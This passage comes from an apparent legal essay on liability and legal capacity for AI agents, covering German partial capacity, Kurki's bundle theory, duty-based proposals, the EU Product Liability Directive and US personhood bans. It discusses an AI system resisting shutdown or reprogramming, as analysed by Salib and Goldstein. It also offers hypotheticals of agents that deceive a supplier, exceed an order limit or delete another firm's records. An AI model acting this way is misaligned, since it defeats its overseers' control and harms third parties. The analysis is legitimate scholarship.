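Schirmer, in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, defends a similar status, which he calls partial legal capacity. He agrees with the Parliament that existing law leaves gaps in responsibility, but thinks full legal personality would lead into a "humanization trap". He argues that Western law ties personality to morality and presumes that persons have the usual rights. Anyone who wanted to deny robots worker protection or constitutional rights would then have to justify the exclusion.

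The trap is probably less dangerous than he suggests, because companies are legal persons and nobody has had to explain why they can't claim sick pay. But the danger is real. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023), an introduction to the subject, describes an unusual American doctrine that gives corporations some constitutional rights.

Partial legal capacity reverses the burden of justification, so the system starts with no rights and anyone who wants to give it one has to show that its function requires it. Schirmer compares this to the Bauhaus principle that form follows function. His main precedent is a German company before it is registered. It can already buy goods and hire staff, because it couldn't get started otherwise, but it has no capacities that depend on registration.

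*Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce* (Gruber, 2014) gives other precedents. An unborn child can inherit, and the civil code protects it against injury before birth. The Federal Court of Justice has recognised limited legal capacity in civil-law partnerships and in associations of flat owners who share a building. Gruber points out that people treated partnerships as single actors, with their own identity and address, long before lawmakers and judges did. Supporters of a legal status for software could argue that businesses already treat AI agents in much the same way.

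Schirmer describes today's autonomous systems as "sophisticated servants". A car drives to get its passenger somewhere, and a trading algorithm trades for whoever deploys it. The restocking agent could therefore make a contract for the furniture maker, but it couldn't own the oak, keep a profit or demand time off. Schirmer thinks the status could also help in criminal law. He leaves protecting AI systems from their masters to the future, and recommends what Germans call driving on sight, or going no faster than you can see ahead.

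These precedents show that German lawmakers and judges can grant legal capacity in parts, but not that they can grant the part a software agent would need. The unborn child can hold rights but cannot act. The partnership and the flat owners' association can own property and owe obligations, and people act for them. The software agent would be able to act without being able to hold anything, a combination missing from both the German precedents and the Hanafi table of capacities.

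### Auer's reply

Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (software agents with legal capacity), calls Teubner's idea of partial legal status a refreshing anachronism and argues that this status is neither needed nor suited to the risks. Teubner relies on sociological theories in which companies and algorithms are both streams of communication. Auer replies that this implies nothing about legal capacity, since one could say the same of ecosystems. If she had to choose, she would rather give legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats.

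Auer also thinks Teubner confuses unpredictability with autonomy. Construction and road traffic involve unpredictable risks too. In private law, autonomy means being able to arrange one's own affairs by legal means, such as making contracts. She sees no reason to think software has this ability just because it surprises its programmer.

Auer's most interesting argument is about incentives. German law makes people liable if they sign for someone else without authority, which gives human representatives a reason to stay within their instructions. Auer doubts that liability could influence software in this way. She sees no reason to program an agent to weigh the risk of losing its own (possibly fictitious) money when it could be programmed not to exceed its authority, which she thinks should be easy with software as intelligent as Teubner imagines.

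That last claim now looks too confident, because the incidents Fourie collected involve agents taking unauthorised actions that their developers did not intend. Auer is still right that a debt is no threat to an agent that owns nothing. But this argument weakens Teubner's position less than it first appears to, because Teubner's rules make the operator pay, and operators respond to the prospect of paying.

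Auer also denies that an uncompensated loss is a gap in the law, because most accidental losses stay with whoever suffers them. If nobody was at fault when the beds went to the wrong city, the hotel bears the loss as bad luck. She would develop the duties of people who program and use agents, and the rules on burden of proof. She and Teubner agree that Germany doesn't need a special strict liability for software at present, but her reason is that nobody yet knows what harm software will do.

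The hotel could fairly object that it would have received compensation if a human dispatcher had made the mistake, and that it had no say in the furniture maker's decision to replace the dispatcher. Auer answers that the comparison with a human fails because an employer can threaten to recover the money from a human employee. But the hotel's claim never depended on whether the employer could recover it.

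Teubner therefore seems right about who should pay, and Auer seems right that partial legal status is unnecessary. The European Commission's expert group reached both conclusions in 2019. German judges have also attributed acts without asking about the actor's legal status. Gruber describes a 2009 case in which a man kept his eBay password in a desk that his wife could open, and she used his account to advertise a necklace in the style of Cartier. The Federal Court of Justice treated him as if he had placed the advertisement himself, because careless account holders make it hard for others to know whom they are dealing with. A court could reason similarly about a furniture maker that gives its login to an AI agent.

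### Kurki's bundle and the two capacities

Teubner and Schirmer assume that legal capacity can be divided into parts, but they don't list them all. The Finnish legal philosopher Visa Kurki tries to list them in his "bundle theory", which *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022) uses to examine German partial capacity.

Most lawyers define a legal person as anyone who holds rights or duties, or has the capacity to hold them. Kurki thinks this definition requires too little. He imagines a woman named Solveig who can own property and make contracts, but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequences. She has a capacity for rights, but it would be strange to call her a legal person. He also points out that animals, and enslaved people in the American South, had some legal protections that look like rights, although lawyers classed them as non-persons.

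On the bundle theory, legal personhood is a cluster of separate legal positions, and someone can have more or fewer of them. Passive personhood consists of positions that require no ability to act, such as claims and protections. Active personhood covers making legal decisions for oneself and being responsible for what one does. An adult has both, and an infant has only the passive kind.

This looks like the classical pair of capacities under new names, and Kurki himself places the German *Rechtsfähigkeit* within passive personhood. But the two schemes draw the line in different places:

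| Legal position | Classical capacities | Kurki's bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Inheriting, or being owed money | Capacity to bear duties | Passive |
| Owing for damage one has done | Capacity to bear duties; German law usually also requires capacity for fault | Active |
| Making a contract | Capacity to act | Active |
| Protection against being killed or owned | Neither | Passive |

The most important mismatch is in the second row. Kurki writes that infants are "not held responsible for their actions", which is roughly true of German law but false of Hanafi law, where a toddler who breaks glass owes compensation for it. Hanafi law groups debts with rights because both need a dhimma, whereas Kurki groups liability with contracts because both normally involve an agent who can respond to rules.

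The last row shows that passive personhood also includes protections that the capacity to bear duties doesn't guarantee. A merchant slave had a dhimma, but his creditors could still have him sold. The classical capacity makes its holder eligible for rights and debts without guaranteeing any particular protection.

Kurki also reverses the order in which an AI system could acquire legal status. Hanafi jurists require the capacity to bear duties first. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019), a chapter of an earlier book, argues that only beings that matter for their own sake can be purely passive legal persons. An AI system that doesn't matter in this way could become a legal person only from the active side, by having duties or exercising legal powers. It might then hold claims as an administrator. In Kurki's example, an AI system runs a foundation that preserves an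 old manuscript, and loses its claims when a newer system replaces it after five years.

### Whose money, and who can cancel

The same chapter contains a distinction that is more useful for the oak order. Kurki separates two questions that people tend to treat as one when they ask whether AI should be a tool, a representative or a person: how far the AI's property and debts are separate from its owner's, and how far it can act without someone else being able to cancel its actions.

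Today's purchasing software has no separate property and no independence, since everything it does counts as an act of the company using it. A teenager's savings are completely separate property, because the father's creditors can't touch them, but the father can still control how the teenager spends them. A merchant slave traded independently, but with a fund only partly separate from his owner's property.

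Teubner's representative would be slightly more independent than a tool, because the company could sometimes disown contracts it made. Kurki notes that if the AI itself were liable to the other party for exceeding its authority, it would need its own property. So when the company disowns the order, either the yard has no claim against the software, or the software needs a fund and its status loses the appeal of requiring no property.

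If a bank owns a subsidiary that an AI system manages, Kurki regards the arrangement as a modern peculium and an extension of the bank, not a separate legal person, because the bank can revoke it at any time. Nobody can revoke the arrangement in Bayern's company without members, so Kurki thinks the AI system itself would be a legal person. He adds, however, that giving it the protections of personhood would probably be a moral mistake.

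The timber yard learns more from the two scales than from the classical capacities. Separateness determines which property the yard can claim against, and independence determines whether someone can undo the order.

### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes the opposite of what Teubner does. AI agents would have legal duties of their own, as broad as those of humans, without becoming legal persons. The paper calls such an agent a "legal actor". The agent's actions count as its own, and it has duties that it can break, but it need not have any rights.

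"Law-Following AI" is mainly concerned with AI henchmen, its term for agents so loyal that they break the law for the people they serve. It focuses most on governments, because an official who replaced reluctant staff with such agents could get illegal orders carried out more easily. The paper therefore argues that developers should have to build agents that refuse illegal instructions.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that rights and duties need not go together. The law protects infants and people in comas without expecting much of them, so it could also place duties on something that has no protected interests. On their view, an agent's capacity to bear duties depends on whether it can reason about a rule and adjust its behaviour. They write that we don't blame a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would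 be reasonable to require it to do so.

They admit that there is one troubling historical example of duties without rights, in which American law imposed duties on enslaved people while denying them rights. They reject this as a model, and suggest that nothing like it has existed since abolition because every natural being that can respond to legal reasoning, which means every human, also deserves rights. They also wonder whether societies could keep withholding rights from AI agents that had become economically important.

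The legal actor is nearly the opposite of al-Dabusi's infant, who could owe a debt before receiving any command to pay it. An AI agent under this proposal would receive commands, because it can process them, but would have nothing to pay a debt with.

### What a duty does when its bearer cannot pay

Suppose the restocking agent falsely tells the timber yard that a bank has guaranteed payment, and the yard delivers the oak on credit. If the agent had a legal duty not to deceive people, it would have broken that duty. The yard couldn't collect any money from the agent, but the duty might help in other ways.

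If a furniture maker uses a software agent, giving the agent legal duties could support a claim against the company. An American employer answers for an employee's wrong only if the employee has committed one. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, argues that software can't commit a wrong unless it has a duty to break. Courts could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe thinks this comparison will get harder as agents copy themselves, erase their memories and deal with hundreds of people at once. It also fails for rules that apply only to AI, such as a statute requiring agents to disclose that they are software, because no human could break them.

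For the false guarantee, though, a court could easily compare the agent with a human without needing a new category of legal actor. Actual duties would mainly be useful for conduct that has no human equivalent.

A breach could also let the yard cancel the deal. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a person should be able to cancel a disadvantageous contract that a lawless agent induced them to accept. This remedy doesn't require the agent to have any money, but it is much less valuable once the furniture maker has sawn up the oak and become insolvent.

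If an agent has legal duties, developers and regulators can also test whether it complies with them before it starts work. O'Keefe and colleagues favour such tests for sensitive government uses, partly because official immunity often blocks claims afterwards. They are unsure how much testing to require of private companies, and there they discuss penalties on the people who develop, possess, deploy or use lawless agents. They warn that companies can blunt these penalties by keeping few assets. An electronic person with a small fund presents the same problem.

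All of this depends on whether training can make an agent obey the law. *Law-Following AI* points out that today's models can already read and reason about statutes, so nobody has to translate laws into code. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) praises the goal of building legality into agents, but objects that developers don't write a trained model's behaviour as fixed rules, so they can't rule out illegal conduct the way ordinary software can block a forbidden command.

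Perfect obedience may not be desirable. Kurki describes a hotel that has promised a suite to a family of four when a family of twelve asks for the whole building. The hotel breaks its contract with the smaller family but finds them a room across the road at a 30 per cent discount, and everyone is better off. An agent that could never breach a duty couldn't do this. O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect agents to comply perfectly with every law either, and leave open how strictly they should comply.

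The idea has attracted much interest among lawyers. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 32 authors. One of them, Peter Salib, has argued elsewhere that, for the most capable systems, imposing duties is the wrong first step.

### Property before duties

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work and can carry out long-term plans. Salib and Goldstein expect such systems to have goals that differ somewhat from those of their owners. An owner whose system shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals would prefer one that shares 80 per cent, and so has a reason to shut down or reprogram the first. The system has a reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals once it is switched off. The result is a prisoner's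 dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

Threatening the system with legal penalties wouldn't change much, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. Kurki suggested that the threat of being disabled could deter an AI system even if it had no self-interest, since being disabled would frustrate its goals. Salib and Goldstein argue that such a threat works only on a system that can otherwise expect to keep running.

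"AI Rights for Human Safety" argues that a right against arbitrary shutdown would not prevent conflict between humans and AI. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and they would lose roughly as much from it as the AI gained. The paper instead proposes the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which companies already have. Humans might then offer computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Each such deal benefits both sides, and the prospect of many more gives both a reason not to fight. A single treaty between humans and AI wouldn't work, because if either side broke it by destroying the other, the destroyed side couldn't sue.

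On this view, private rights have to come before enforceable duties. An AI system that owns property and expects to earn more has something a court can take away. Giving it these rights is a much better answer to the problem of a debtor with no money than postponing the debt, as the Majalla does for children.

The proposal is more convincing as a criticism of duties without property than as a route to peace. Peace would require AI systems to prefer years of trade to taking what they want, and humans to go on having something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable for longer than many people expect, even if AI became better at everything, because AI labour might be too valuable to use on some tasks. They also acknowledge that these rights would not solve every problem. AI companies would lose control of extremely valuable property, which would give them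 a strong reason to lobby against the change.

The rights would also let Salib and Goldstein's system buy oak for itself and owe the price, whereas Schirmer's servant buys it for the furniture maker. If the system bought oak for the furniture maker, someone would still have to decide which of them was the yard's customer.

### Gradual personhood as a precaution

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes using ordinary company law to introduce a limited legal status in stages. An AI system would run the daily business of an operating company, which could own assets and make contracts. A holding company controlled by a human would own the operating company and act as its director, with the power to veto decisions and shut the system down. The legal status would belong to the operating company, and the software would have none.

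The articles of association would limit what the operating company could do. The company would keep half its net profit, and the other half would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including work on the possible recognition of artificial entities. It would publish quarterly reports and have an outside audit every year. A serious breach, such as a violation of criminal law, would suspend the AI system's autonomy immediately, while other problems, such as a persistent lack of revenue, would lead to a review. Brensing is developing a pilot version in Cyprus.

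Brensing thinks the precautionary principle, which European lawmakers apply to environmental risks, supports building reversible institutions now, while nobody can tell whether advanced AI systems are conscious. The reason is that treating a conscious system as an object may do serious and irreversible harm, whereas treating an unconscious one as though it mattered only wastes money and creates some legal complications.

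The possibility that AI systems suffer doesn't support this structure very well. A precaution against suffering should protect the system, but here the rights belong to a company and a human can still switch the software off. Brensing says the framework addresses only legal agency and makes no claim about moral status. If so, the argument for it has to rest on making responsibility clearer.

Responsibility would be clearer in one respect, since the timber yard would know which company had ordered the oak. Brensing also says the holding company bears ultimate liability, but a parent company doesn't normally owe its subsidiary's debts. To the objection that the structure might shield the people behind it, Brensing replies that courts can pierce the corporate veil, but they rarely do. A written guarantee from the holding company would be simpler. Without one, the yard could usually collect only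 what the operating company owned.

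## Laws that keep liability on people and companies

Legislators have shown little interest in partial or gradual legal status for software. Recent laws in Europe and the United States continue to treat AI systems as property and change the rules for the people and companies that make or use them. The European Union now treats software as a product, so manufacturers must pay for certain kinds of harm caused by defects in their software. California no longer lets defendants argue in their defense that the AI was to blame. Several other American states have declared that an AI system cannot be a legal person.

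### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces one from 1985. Under both, a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the 1985 directive. Article 4 of the new one explicitly includes software, alongside electricity and raw materials.

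The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only products from after 9 December, and the old directive covers only those from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

The recitals in the agreed text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which explain the purpose of its articles, treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. A restocking agent that a furniture maker rents by the month is therefore a product. The directive doesn't cover free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into something it sells is liable for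 that part too. Information isn't a product either, so if a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, a court will have to decide whether the software was defective or the information was merely wrong.

Liability falls on the manufacturer and on the maker of any defective component that the manufacturer built in or allowed others to add. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, the victim can claim from the company that warehouses and ships the product. A shop is liable only if the victim can't identify any of these companies and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them, and no contract can limit the claim.

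Deployers are missing from this list. A furniture maker that buys a driverless forklift owes nothing under the directive when the forklift hits someone, although it may be liable under other law. It counts as a manufacturer only if it builds the forklift, sells it under its own name, or substantially modifies it outside the original maker's control. Januschewsky (2026) reasons in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, that software tools used only by their author never reach the market. That is true, but it may not exempt them, because the directive also covers products that a business develops for itself and puts into service without selling.

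### Systems that keep learning

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public can rightly expect. Usefulness doesn't matter, so an agent that is merely bad at buying oak isn't defective. Courts judging safety must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the European Union's recitals, a company whose product can start to behave unexpectedly must still pay for the resulting harm. Saparwadi and colleagues at one point suggested excusing the principal for this kind of behaviour.

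Manufacturers have traditionally been able to escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They can still use this defence, but not for defects in software or updates, or for the lack of a needed safety update, if the matter is within their control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can send updates. A forklift maker that sends out a faulty update in the third year after the sale therefore can't use this defence.

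A victim normally loses the right to claim ten years after the product reached the market. But if an AI system changes substantially through learning, the recitals treat it as a new product, and the ten years restart from the date of the change.

Under the directive, warnings help manufacturers less than they helped the chatbot company in Hangzhou, because a manufacturer can't make a dangerous product safe by listing everything that might go wrong with it.

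### Proving a defect

The victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. This is hard when most of the evidence is in a developer's logs. Once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and present it in a form people can understand. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

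Courts also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A forklift that drives through a wall would probably count too, but one that drives into a gap ten centimetres too narrow might not.

The most important presumption for AI applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure. The victim then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

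A manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was on the market and under its control. This defence could matter a great deal for AI because developers often can't predict what a model will do, so they may argue that no known test would have revealed the problem. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports the opposite conclusion, and judges will have to reconcile the two. Member states may also drop the defence in some circumstances. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a survey updated in August 2026, found that nine countries were keeping it, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft left it out. A victim of an undiscoverable defect could therefore be entitled to compensation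 in Finland but not in Germany.

### Losses outside the directive

Only human beings can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but excludes property that the victim uses exclusively for work. The neighbour can claim if the forklift runs over her foot or her bicycle, but not if it crushes the pallets of stock in her warehouse.

The rule for data is narrower still. Suppose a freelance designer keeps client files and holiday photographs on one laptop, and a defective AI tool destroys the laptop and everything on it. The law covers the laptop, because she also uses it privately, and the photographs, but not the client files. It also excludes any file she used for both work and private purposes, because the drafters feared that covering such data would lead to too many lawsuits.

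The directive also excludes purely financial loss, so it doesn't cover most of what can go wrong when an agent buys and sells. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its client to bear the losses from an AI agent. The directive doesn't change that, because it makes the seller of an agent pay for harm to people, not for lost money. A timber yard that turned away another buyer couldn't claim under the directive, both because it is a company and because it lost only money. It would have to rely on contract law or the general law of fault, which the directive doesn't change.

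The directive also doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance. If a liable company is insolvent, member states may set up a scheme to compensate the victims, preferably without public money.

### Late national laws

Member states must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on the 27th. In Austria, Januschewsky found on 4 December that consultation on a ministry draft had ended three weeks earlier and that the government had not yet sent parliament a bill.

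A directive binds governments and doesn't apply directly to private companies, so someone injured by a defective AI product in a country that hasn't yet passed a new law to implement it will probably have to sue under the old one.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, but later withdrew it. The directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. It could have helped people whose complaint was about a careless deployer rather than a defective product.

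In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) quotes the reason given in the Commission's work programme, "No foreseeable agreement". A week later, a Commission official told a parliamentary committee that the main reason was the difficulty of the file. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that supporters in the European Parliament instead blamed pressure from the technology industry, and that one of them, Axel Voss, warned of a "Wild West". The announcement came just after the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says this may have influenced the Commission, but that the proposal's prospects had not looked good even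 before the summit. These explanations are compatible, since governments that listen to industry are less likely to agree on new liability rules. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025.

The argument has since revived. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a parliamentary debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

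Neither argument is quite right. The new Product Liability Directive already treats an AI system that injures someone much like van Sparrentak's charger, so a further law would mainly matter for other kinds of loss and for defendants who aren't manufacturers. The AI Act sets safety duties and fines but gives victims no claim for compensation. A breach of its rules might help a victim prove a defect, but parts of the Act are not yet in force, and the reform Kokalari led through Parliament delayed a core part further.

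### California's ban on blaming the AI

California passed a much shorter law, Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and added a single section to the state's Civil Code. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers everyone from the company that trained a model to the furniture maker that used it.

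In California, a deployer can no longer defend itself by arguing that it only started the agent and that the agent then did the damage by its own choice. That argument would follow the logic of the Majalla's rule on wells.

Defendants keep all their other defences and may still bring evidence about causation or foreseeability. PolicyRisk's *California AB 316* notes that they may also bring evidence about the fault of other people or companies. The furniture maker can't defend itself by saying "the forklift chose that route", but it can argue that no sensible company would have expected the forklift to choose it, or that the developer ignored reports of similar accidents. These arguments are similar enough that a good lawyer will often be able to turn the forbidden one into a permitted one about foreseeability.

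The section also creates no new claim. The victim must still show that the defendant is liable under ordinary law, which in California generally means showing a lack of reasonable care. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Even so, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet as opponents, and the California Federation of Labor Unions among the supporters.

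The law is probably most useful early in a lawsuit, because a victim doesn't have to spend time and money answering arguments like the one Air Canada made about its chatbot. It may also matter more as agents become more independent, since the excuse that the agent acted alone would otherwise become more plausible.

### State bans on AI personhood

By June 2026, at least nine US state legislatures had considered or passed laws denying that AI can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Idaho and Utah bar any government entity from recognising AI as a legal person.

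| State | Status | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | No government recognition of AI as a legal person |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Similar to Idaho |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Similar to Idaho |
| Tennessee | Passed both houses in April 2026; reportedly signed | AI is outside the definition of a person |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; did not become law | No personhood for AI |
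| Ohio | In committee; last recorded hearing in November 2025 | No personhood, property or liability for AI |

AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed the bill in April, but The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June. The governor probably signed it, since it had passed by 26 votes to 6 and 93 to 2 and had been on the governor's desk since mid-April.

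The sponsors give different reasons for their bills. Cody Maynard, who introduced Oklahoma's, told a reporter that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than a hammer. He worried about people wanting to marry AI companions and about confusion over whether AI systems are sentient. After the bill failed, he said he would look at bringing back some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Thad Claggett, Ohio's sponsor, shares some of these concerns and has a religious objection, but he also wants to stop people from avoiding blame. He told News From The States that courts should be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

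Only Claggett's second reason bears on who pays. The comparison with a hammer is less helpful on that question, because the law doesn't make people pay for everything their tools do. A court that knows an AI system is not a person still needs a rule that makes somebody else liable. Ohio's House Bill 469 would supply one. Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) explains that the bill would hold users of AI systems liable and require developers, manufacturers and owners to prioritize safety. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the 2025–2026 session ends.

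The White House intervened against a Missouri bill to ban AI personhood and harmful deepfakes, according to The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*.

### How much a ban on personhood blocks

A judge could reasonably decide either way on whether a ban on AI personhood also rules out a narrower status, because lawyers dispute what a legal person is. If a legal person is anything that can hold a right or owe a duty, then imposing even one duty on an AI agent makes it a person, and a court in Idaho would have to refuse to impose it. On Kurki's view, personhood is a cluster of legal positions, and one duty is not enough. O'Keefe and colleagues designed their "legal actor" to have duties without being a person, so they would presumably expect it to survive a ban like Idaho's.

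Ohio's bill, which is much more specific, would bar AI systems from owning property and from "bearing liability", removing almost all of their capacity to bear duties. It would rule out an electronic person with its own fund. It might still allow Teubner's representative, since that neither owns nor owes anything, and it might allow an AI system to have a duty if only the deployer had to pay for a breach.

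Ohio's bill would also stop an AI system from holding a leadership position in a business. This seems to address Bayern's company without members. A ban on recognising AI as a person wouldn't prevent that arrangement, because the company is the legal person and the software needs no legal status of its own. Even the leadership rule might not apply to a company formed in another state.

Whether Tennessee's bill rules out legal personhood for AI could depend on its exact wording. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) describes the bill as excluding AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". A company is a legal person without being a natural person, so an exclusion limited to those terms would leave room for AI to become an artificial person too. But the wiki's other account describes the bill as excluding AI from legal personhood in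 general, which would leave much less room.

None of these bans threatens ordinary contracts made through software, because the electronic transactions acts never relied on the software having any legal capacity.

The Regulatory Review criticises the bans as premature and too categorical, because research on AI cognition is continuing and Anthropic describes the moral status of its own model as "deeply uncertain". It also objects that each law closes the question permanently, but a legislature can repeal or amend an ordinary statute. A ban keeps judges and officials from recognising an AI system on their own initiative, which leaves the decision with elected lawmakers. That arrangement is sensible for liability, but harder to defend if an AI system turns out to have interests of its own, because it would have no vote and no standing to ask for the law to change.

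### The case for this approach, and the gap it leaves

These laws put the cost of harm on people and companies that can pay, buy insurance and change what they do. A developer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to test its forklift, and a furniture maker that can't blame its agent has a reason to set limits on it. Victims don't have to find out how much money a machine owns, and companies can't reduce their liability by assigning dangerous work to a machine with little money. Legislators can also pass these laws without first settling whether software has a mind.

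The main objection is that fault rules and defect rules can both leave nobody liable. Suppose the forklift has a better safety record than any human driver, and the furniture maker maintains and supervises it well. It misjudges a turn and breaks a visitor's leg, though nobody was careless. Whether the forklift was defective depends on how much safety the public can expect, and the forklift's maker will argue that nobody can expect more than the safest forklift on sale. If the court agrees, the visitor gets nothing from either company. If a human driver had carelessly made the same turn, the driver's employer would normally have paid.

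The presumptions in the Product Liability Directive help when it is hard to prove what went wrong, but much less when everyone agrees on the facts and the only question is whether one bad decision makes a good machine defective. California's law wouldn't help the visitor either, because the furniture maker can win by showing that it took reasonable care. Nor would the withdrawn AI Liability Directive have helped, since it was meant to make fault claims easier to prove and the visitor has no fault to prove.

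Auer would call this bad luck and leave the loss with the visitor. Lawmakers who disagree can make the operator strictly liable, as the European Parliament proposed in 2020, or hold a company to the standard that would apply if a human had been driving. Neither remedy requires giving the forklift legal status, so the gap is a better reason to change the rules for operators than to make the forklift itself liable.

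The Product Liability Directive bars countries from making manufacturers' liability for defects stricter than it does, but lets them keep their own rules on liability that rests on other grounds. Denmark's draft law, as Reed Smith describes it, would require a distributor to prove that it did not make a defective product dangerous. A court may eventually have to decide whether the directive permits this.

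## The same two incidents under each approach

The cases of the broken glass, the spoiled dates and the forty tonnes of oak are hard to compare because the sums and the victims differ. Applying each approach to the same two incidents, with fixed figures, shows more clearly how much money depends on the choice.

### The facts

A company uses an AI agent to buy packaging. It has set a limit of €50,000 on any order but hasn't told its suppliers.

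In Incident A, the agent orders €180,000 worth of boxes printed with the company's logo. The supplier has never dealt with the company before and doesn't know about the limit. It makes the boxes, which nobody else wants, and the company refuses to pay.

In Incident B, the agent gets into another firm's database while looking for prices and deletes the firm's customer records. The firm has no contract with the company and loses €400,000.

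Some approaches depend on two more figures. The company has put €100,000 into a separate fund for the agent, and the agent itself would sell for €20,000, a high price for software. The company is solvent. The incidents are unconnected, so the whole fund is available for each.

### Incident A: the order for €180,000

In the table, "unsettled" means the result rests on a proposal or on law that courts have not yet clearly applied to AI agents. The rows for the child and the merchant slave are analogies, because classical jurists did not consider whether software could have a dhimma.

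| Approach | Is the order valid? | Who is bound? | Who pays? | Supplier recovers | Who bears the shortfall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning child | Only if the company ratifies it | Nobody, once the company refuses | Nobody | €0 | Supplier, €180,000 |
| Hanafi merchant slave | Yes | The agent | The fund, then the agent's sale price | €120,000 | Supplier, €60,000 |
| Restricted agency, strict version | Yes (unsettled) | The company | The company | €180,000 | Nobody |
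| Electronic agent statutes | Yes | The company | The company | €180,000 | Nobody |
| Singapore majority's test | Yes (unsettled for AI agents) | The company | The company | €180,000 | Nobody |
| Electronic person, or company without members, with only the fund | Yes, if the law lets it trade (unsettled) | The new legal person | The fund | €100,000 | Supplier, €80,000 |
| Software as a representative | Only if the agent had, or seemed to have, authority (unsettled) | The company, if so | The company, if so | €180,000 or €0 | Nobody, or supplier, €180,000 |
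| Recent liability laws | Left to contract law | The company | The company | €180,000 | Nobody |

Under the merchant slave rule, the supplier first takes the €100,000 fund and then has the agent sold for €20,000, which leaves €60,000 of the €180,000 unpaid. The supplier could claim the rest only once the agent was free, and software would never be freed. If the law gave the agent a status backed only by its fund, there would be no sale, and the supplier would recover €100,000 and lose €80,000. The Shafi'i rule, as Akyüz and Hacak describe it, gives the same result, because the creditors couldn't have the trader sold.

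The company's €50,000 limit either has no effect or, where rules on an agent's authority apply, may undo the whole order, but it never leads to a payment of €50,000.

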